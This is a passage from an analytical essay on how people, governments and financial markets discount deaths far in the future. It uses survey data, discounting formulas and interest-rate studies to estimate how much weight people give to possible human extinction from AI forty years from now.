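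How much a real person has left to lose depends on their age. A ten-year-old can expect 43 per cent of his remaining years to fall more than forty years from now, so extinction in forty years would take 43 per cent as much from him as extinction today, before any discounting. The figure is 25 per cent for a thirty-year-old and 4 per cent for a fifty-year-old. Discounting over the forty years reduces the loss by more than ageing does only if the annual rate is above about 2 per cent for the ten-year-old, 3.4 per cent for the thirty-year-old and 8 per cent for the fifty-year-old.

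The ten-year-old would lose less from extinction in forty years than from extinction now, mainly because he would already have lived those forty years. The risk of dying earlier explains very little of the difference, because he has a 94 per cent chance of reaching fifty. The smaller loss therefore gives him no reason to think he will escape extinction.

The dispute about discount rates therefore matters most for the young. A fifty-year-old can expect to have almost none of her own life left to lose in an event forty years away, so it hardly matters whether she discounts that loss. A child can expect to have decades left by then, so most of the disagreement about how much is at stake for her comes from the discount rate.

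### How medical progress would change the sums

The American table holds death rates at their 2024 levels. Arias and colleagues explain that a table for people born in a given year would require forecasts of future death rates, which will probably fall. The United Nations projects that world life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, according to *Dawn*'s article *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

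Asian Americans had a life expectancy of 85.8 years in 2024, 6.8 years above the national average. At the pace the United Nations projects, the national average would take about fifty years to rise that much. The table compares what people would lose from extinction in forty years under national and Asian American death rates.

| Age today | Years lost, all Americans | Years lost, Asian Americans |
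|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| 30 | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The proportional increase is largest for the fifty-year-old, whose chance of being alive in forty years rises from 28 to 47 per cent. With lower death rates, she could no longer be confident of dying before an extinction forty years from now, although she would still have only a few years to lose.

Greater medical progress would increase the loss further, though discounting limits the increase. If medicine cut the hazard in the formula from 1/40 to 1/1,400, the level Bostrom hopes superintelligence would achieve, the undiscounted loss from extinction in forty years would rise from 37 to 97 per cent of remaining life. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would rise only from 11 to 29 per cent, because discounting reduces the loss to 30 per cent even for someone who would otherwise never die.

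Death rates could also rise. Bostrom thinks a sharp change around the time AGI becomes possible is more likely to be a rise than a fall, because somewhat weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or autonomous drones, or could provoke a major war. If the annual death rate doubled to 1/20 from today, extinction in forty years would take away only 14 per cent of a person's expected remaining life without discounting, and 4 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The loss would be smaller only because the person would be more likely to die of something else first.

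## How people discount distant deaths in practice

In surveys and experiments, how much people discount distant deaths depends heavily on how far ahead researchers ask them to look. The discount rates people show in experiments spanning months or a few years would make any death forty years away negligible. People discount much less when they choose directly between saving lives now and saving lives decades later.

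### Choosing between lives now and lives later

The most direct evidence comes from three American telephone surveys that Cropper, Aydede and Portney reported in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). In late 1990 they questioned about 1,000 Maryland households, half about lives saved in 25 years and half about lives saved in 100 years. In 1991 they questioned 564 households around Washington, mostly about delays of 25 and 50 years, and then a national sample of 1,000 about delays of five or ten years.

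In a typical question, respondents heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years. The government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. One would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then asked again with a different number of later lives, to find roughly what number would make each person switch programmes. The table gives the median respondent's answers.

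| Delay | Later lives worth as much as one life today | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7% |
| 50 years | 11 | 5% |
| 100 years | 44 | 4% |

Respondents were not asked about forty years, but interpolating between the answers for 25 and 50 years suggests that the median American valued about nine lives in forty years as much as one life today. On that estimate, a death in forty years had about 11 per cent of the weight of a death today, which corresponds to a constant discount rate of about 5.5 per cent a year.

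Respondents disagreed widely around the median. Thirty-eight per cent would rather save 100 people today than 4,000 people in 25 years. At the other extreme, about one in ten chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives, and some of them said they felt responsible for future generations.

The reasons people gave suggest that they cared more about later deaths than the ratios imply. In the Washington survey, 32 per cent of those who always chose to save lives now said that one should live day by day. But 31 per cent said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said that the future was uncertain. These people doubted that the later victims would need the programme, or that it would work as described, which is different from caring less about their deaths. The hope that technology will save people also applies better to pollution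 than to unfriendly AI, where the technology is the danger.

Self-interest seems to have played a fairly small part. Only 6.5 per cent of the same group said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. In the national survey, 40 per cent of respondents said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than the others to choose saving lives now. Older people did discount more, as one would expect if they doubted they would live to benefit. For delays of 25 years or more, each extra decade of age added about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly discount rate.

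Having children under 18 at home added about 1.5 points. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, and expect them to look after themselves in 25 years. Being grown up would not protect their children from extinction, so these parents might answer differently about it.

The national survey also included a choice between saving younger and older people, with no delay. The median respondent thought that saving one 20-year-old was worth as much as saving eight 60-year-olds, a much larger ratio than their remaining years would justify. People who give the young so much extra weight have some reason to worry about extinction in forty years, since most of its victims would be under sixty.

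### Why a short-term rate should not be compounded

Most experiments on impatience involve money and much shorter delays. Researchers might ask someone to choose between $100 today and a larger sum in six months, and raise the larger sum until the person is willing to wait. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) combines 927 estimates from 56 such studies. The average discount rate was 80 per cent a year.

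They think this is far too high, because researchers tend to discard results that look absurd, and a negative discount rate looks more absurd than a very large positive one. After correcting for this, they prefer an average of 33 per cent, although other corrections gave estimates as low as 15 per cent. They admit that discarded results could explain only part of the apparent bias, since many experiments offered no choice that would reveal a negative rate.

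Even 33 per cent is far above the rate of around 5 per cent that Growiec and Prettner give for models of the whole economy. One reason is that the experiments partly measure how short of money people are. A student who can't pay this month's rent may sensibly refuse a 33 per cent return, but her refusal reveals little about how much she values her life at sixty. Matousek and colleagues found higher rates among students and for choices about health, which people cannot easily borrow or save. Using real rather than imaginary rewards made no systematic difference.

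Compounding a discount rate of 33 per cent a year over forty years would make one life today worth about 90,000 lives in 2066. At the uncorrected rate of 80 per cent, it would be worth 16 billion, nearly twice the world's present population. Hardly anyone would accept either figure, because people don't apply the same yearly rate to every delay.

Many psychologists and economists think people discount hyperbolically, which means that the yearly rate falls as the delay gets longer. In one common version, a benefit or harm after *t* years has a weight of

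1 / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* is the rate for the first year. With *k* at 0.33, the weight after one year is 75 per cent, the same as with ordinary compounding. After forty years it is 7 per cent, whereas compounding leaves about a thousandth of 1 per cent. The next table shows how many later lives would equal one life today under each method, alongside the median answers from the American surveys.

| Delay | Median answer | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.33 | 33% compounded |
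|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 3 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 25 years | 6 | 9 | 1,250 |
| 50 years | 11 | 18 | 1.6 million |
| 100 years | 44 | 34 | 2.4 trillion |

The hyperbolic formula is quite close to what people said about lives, although its starting rate comes mostly from experiments with money. Compounding is already far from their answers at ten years.

However, Matousek and colleagues found little connection between the length of the delay and the discount rate, which seems to count against hyperbolic discounting. Their evidence is weak for long delays, because the average delay in their data was only about four years and they mostly compared different experiments. Cropper and colleagues asked similar questions about delays of up to a century and found that the rate fell steeply as the delay grew.

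A simpler theory produces much the same pattern. In it, people make a single deduction for anything that isn't immediate, and then discount at a constant rate. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate this deduction at about 6 per cent for money and 25 per cent for other rewards.

Suppose someone deducts 25 per cent from the value of everything in the future and then discounts at 3 per cent a year. If researchers test her with a delay of one year, she will appear to discount at 37 per cent a year. With a delay of one month, the annual rate will appear to be over 3,000 per cent. With a delay of forty years, it will appear to be only 3.7 per cent, because the single deduction is spread over the whole period. She would give a death in forty years 23 per cent of the weight of a death today. The 25 per cent deduction would be the same for a death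 in five years, so it gives her no reason to worry less about a death in forty.

### The rates governments use

Officials have to compare deaths at different dates whenever they regulate something that kills slowly, such as a chemical that causes cancer but may not kill people until decades after exposure. They usually estimate when the deaths would occur, put a value on them, and discount that value to the present.

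Cropper and Sussman (1990), in *Valuing Future Risks to Life*, show that in a standard model of lifetime saving, a person should discount a risk to her own later life at the interest rate she faces. Suppose a woman of forty would pay $1,000 at sixty to avoid a risk to her life at that age, and she can earn 3 per cent a year after inflation. She should pay no more than $554 now to remove that risk, because she could put the $554 in the bank and have $1,000 at sixty.

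In *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs*, Cropper and Portney (1990) distinguish this calculation from the problem of comparing people born at different times. Extinction in forty years raises both problems. The woman's reasoning covers the risk to people now alive, but not how to weigh the deaths of those born in the meantime.

People do not seem to dismiss risks just because they come late in life. *Two types of age effects in the demand for reductions in mortality*, based on a national survey of Americans, found some support for the theory that people expect to gain more from reducing health risks that arise later in their lives. But the value they expected from reducing risks at future ages fell as they grew older.

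American regulators use guidance from 2003, which the government replaced in 2023 and restored in 2025. It sets annual discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and applies them to lives as well as money. If preventing a death today is worth $10 million, preventing a cancer death twenty years after exposure is worth $5.5 million at the lower rate and $2.6 million at the higher one. After forty years, the values are $3.1 million and $0.7 million. Cropper and colleagues found it comforting that the public seemed to agree with this treatment, because the median respondent discounted lives and money at similar rates over five years (17 and 20 per cent). But both rates are far above the official ones, so the public agreed only with treating lives and money alike.

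HM Treasury uses a separate discount rate for health and life, which is 1.5 per cent for the first thirty years. The table compares the official and measured weights for a death forty years away.

| Basis | Weight of a death in forty years |
|---|---|
| HM Treasury, health and life | 56% |
| US guidance, lower rate | 31% |
| Typical economic model, 5% | 14% |
| Median American in the surveys | about 11% |
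| US guidance, higher rate | 7% |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.33 | 7% |
| 33% compounded | 0.001% |

Excluding the last row, which comes from misusing a short-term rate, ordinary discounting gives distant deaths between 7 and 56 per cent of the weight of deaths today. Using the median American's weight, a 10 per cent chance of extinction in forty years would count as much as a 1.1 per cent chance today. That is higher than the average person's chance of dying from any cause in a year, and few people would call it negligible.

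### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People may not act on what they say in surveys, so researchers have also studied their behaviour. Someone who expects to die early has less reason to save. During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod found in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) that Americans had tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' published judgement of the danger of nuclear war, stood closer to midnight. Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett studied individuals in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) and found that people who thought nuclear war less likely saved more.

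These are correlations, and the clock has moved too rarely to provide much evidence on its own. People who expect a war may also be gloomier or poorer than others, which could affect how much they save. Still, the studies suggest that a danger with no fixed date can influence household decisions. They do not show that frightened people do more to prevent the danger, and Growiec and Prettner's paradox is one reason such people might do less.

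### What interest rates can reveal

If enough people saved less because of AI, lenders would be scarcer and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to work out what investors expect. They pointed out that expecting either a good or a bad outcome would raise rates, because people who expect AI to make them rich have less need to save, and people who expect it to kill them may never spend their savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth may raise them while a risk of extinction lowers them.

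Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They observed that real interest rates (rates minus inflation) were low on loans of thirty to fifty years, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since then. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate in the United States at 2.75 per cent. This was the highest for over twenty years, but he thought it far below what it would be if investors expected the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year. By August it was around 3 per cent (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

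Little of this increase seems to come from fear. Investors told Robertson that a main cause was heavy borrowing by governments and by technology companies building data centres. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, and about 70 per cent of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity.

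Interest rates are a poor instrument for detecting a moderate risk of extinction, however. Adding the yearly chance of extinction, *M*, to Ramsey's formula for the discount rate gives approximately

*r* = *δ* + *ηg* + *M*

A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over forty years is about 0.26 per cent a year, so it would raise interest rates by only a quarter of a percentage point. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have moved by about 3.5 points since the pandemic for other reasons. By contrast, growth of 30 per cent a year would add about 30 points if *η* were 1. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but they are almost no help in telling whether investors put the chance of extinction at zero or 10 per cent.

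At today's real interest rates, investors as a whole cannot be nearly certain that everyone will die within a decade or two, unless they are failing to act on that belief. If pure time preference contributes 0.5 points to a real rate of 3 per cent and expected growth contributes 1.5, that leaves 1 point for extinction, or about a one in four chance over thirty years. If growth contributes 2.5 points, that leaves nothing for extinction.

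People who expect AI to kill them within a few decades might well not act on that belief. Someone who spends her savings because she expects to die will be poor if she is wrong. Since her savings matter only if she lives to use them, she could reasonably keep saving. Most people also cannot borrow large sums for thirty years, even if they expect to die before repaying them.

Later research has complicated the link between AI and interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will be worth more to them afterwards. In the model, their expectations alone raise one-year interest rates from about 3 per cent to between 10 and 16 per cent. If the model is right, rates should rise well before the technology exists.

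Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined thirty dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which AI companies released new models. They found that long-term US government bond yields (the returns investors receive) fell after the releases. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and it lasted about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, yields should rise after such news.

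In their basic model, investors responded to the average release either by expecting slower growth in consumption or by lowering their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. That outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and bond yields can't be used to tell which. The second interpretation is hard to accept for all thirty releases because the reductions, if permanent, would have added up to nearly 3 percentage points, which would require an implausibly high starting estimate.

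*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which built on an earlier version of this work, compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell after closed releases and rose after open ones, which is further reason to doubt that investors respond to all AI progress in the same way.

Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that investors accept a lower return on US government debt after good news about AI because the news makes the debt safer, not because they fear doom. Faster growth brings the government much more tax revenue but adds little to its spending. Lustig and his colleagues calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot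 tell from their data which explanation is right. The results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but do not show whether any of them fear it.

### Whether people care about anything twenty years away

Herd (2024) claimed in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* that "people usually barely care about possibilities even twenty years out". He thought this was obvious from talking to people and watching politics and business, and concluded that warnings about AI should focus on the near future.

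The surveys of lives saved only partly support the claim. Interpolating between the answers for ten and 25 years suggests that the median American would have treated five deaths in twenty years as equal to one today. Each later death would then have 20 per cent of the weight of a death today, which is low but implies more than barely caring. Herd's description fits the 38 per cent who preferred saving 100 people now to saving 4,000 in 25 years, but it is quite wrong about the one in ten who favoured saving lives in the future.

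Financial behaviour does not fit the claim very well either. An investor who buys a thirty-year bond at a real yield of 3 per cent values a dollar in thirty years at about 41 cents today. Many such investors are pension funds, or plan to sell the bond long before then, so this is weaker evidence about individuals than about the institutions they rely on. But people do pay into pensions and take out long mortgages, which they would not do if they didn't care what happened in twenty years.

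Herd also found that people he talked to often began by saying that AI would not kill humans, but later revealed that they thought this mainly because they did not expect general AI in their lifetimes. If this is common, people who seem indifferent to a distant death often just doubt that AI will arrive that soon. "That's decades away" can express either view. Herd's evidence is anecdotal, but his point is plausible, and it implies that people could change their minds quickly if they came to expect powerful AI within ten years.

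### Discounting, disbelief and helplessness

A commenter called Seed told Herd that another reason people ignore what may happen in twenty years is that they cannot see how their choices affect it. Herd agreed that people would care more if their decisions clearly mattered. He added that this is hard to show with AI, because serious people disagree about whether to slow development or speed up defensive technology.

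For a selfish person, the sense of helplessness is justified. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is that reducing the risk of catastrophe by one in a million costs about $80 million. A woman who gave $1,000 would therefore reduce her own chance of being killed by about one in 80 billion. If she values her life at $10 million, that reduction is worth roughly a hundredth of a cent to her. She has no selfish reason to give, however firmly she believes in the danger and however little she discounts the future.

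Most individuals' inaction on AI is therefore very weak evidence of how they regard distant deaths. Their views about what governments should do are better evidence, because a law or tax binds everyone and can change the risk noticeably.

Disbelief is probably also part of the explanation. Growiec and Prettner note that people easily dismiss dangers that have never materialised, and extinction must be one of these, since nobody would survive to learn from it. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction will be no more worried by a forecast that it will happen in five years than by one that it will happen in forty.

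Discounting predicts that a person who ignored the danger only because it was distant would become much more concerned as the expected date approached. If the median answers about saving lives are a guide, people give a death five years away nearly four times the weight of one forty years away.

Coleman and colleagues' survey, described earlier, is the best available evidence on what people would want society to do, though it covered extinction from any cause and the only period it specified was a hundred years. Respondents typically thought extinction was possible and wanted society to prevent it, but ranked it below problems such as healthcare and poverty.

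Most people seem to have thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority. Asking people about the death of a single city lowered the chance of extinction at which they would prioritize preventing it, but this threshold was still nearly twice the 5 per cent chance that the median American expected. It is therefore not very surprising that the question did not significantly change how people divided resources.
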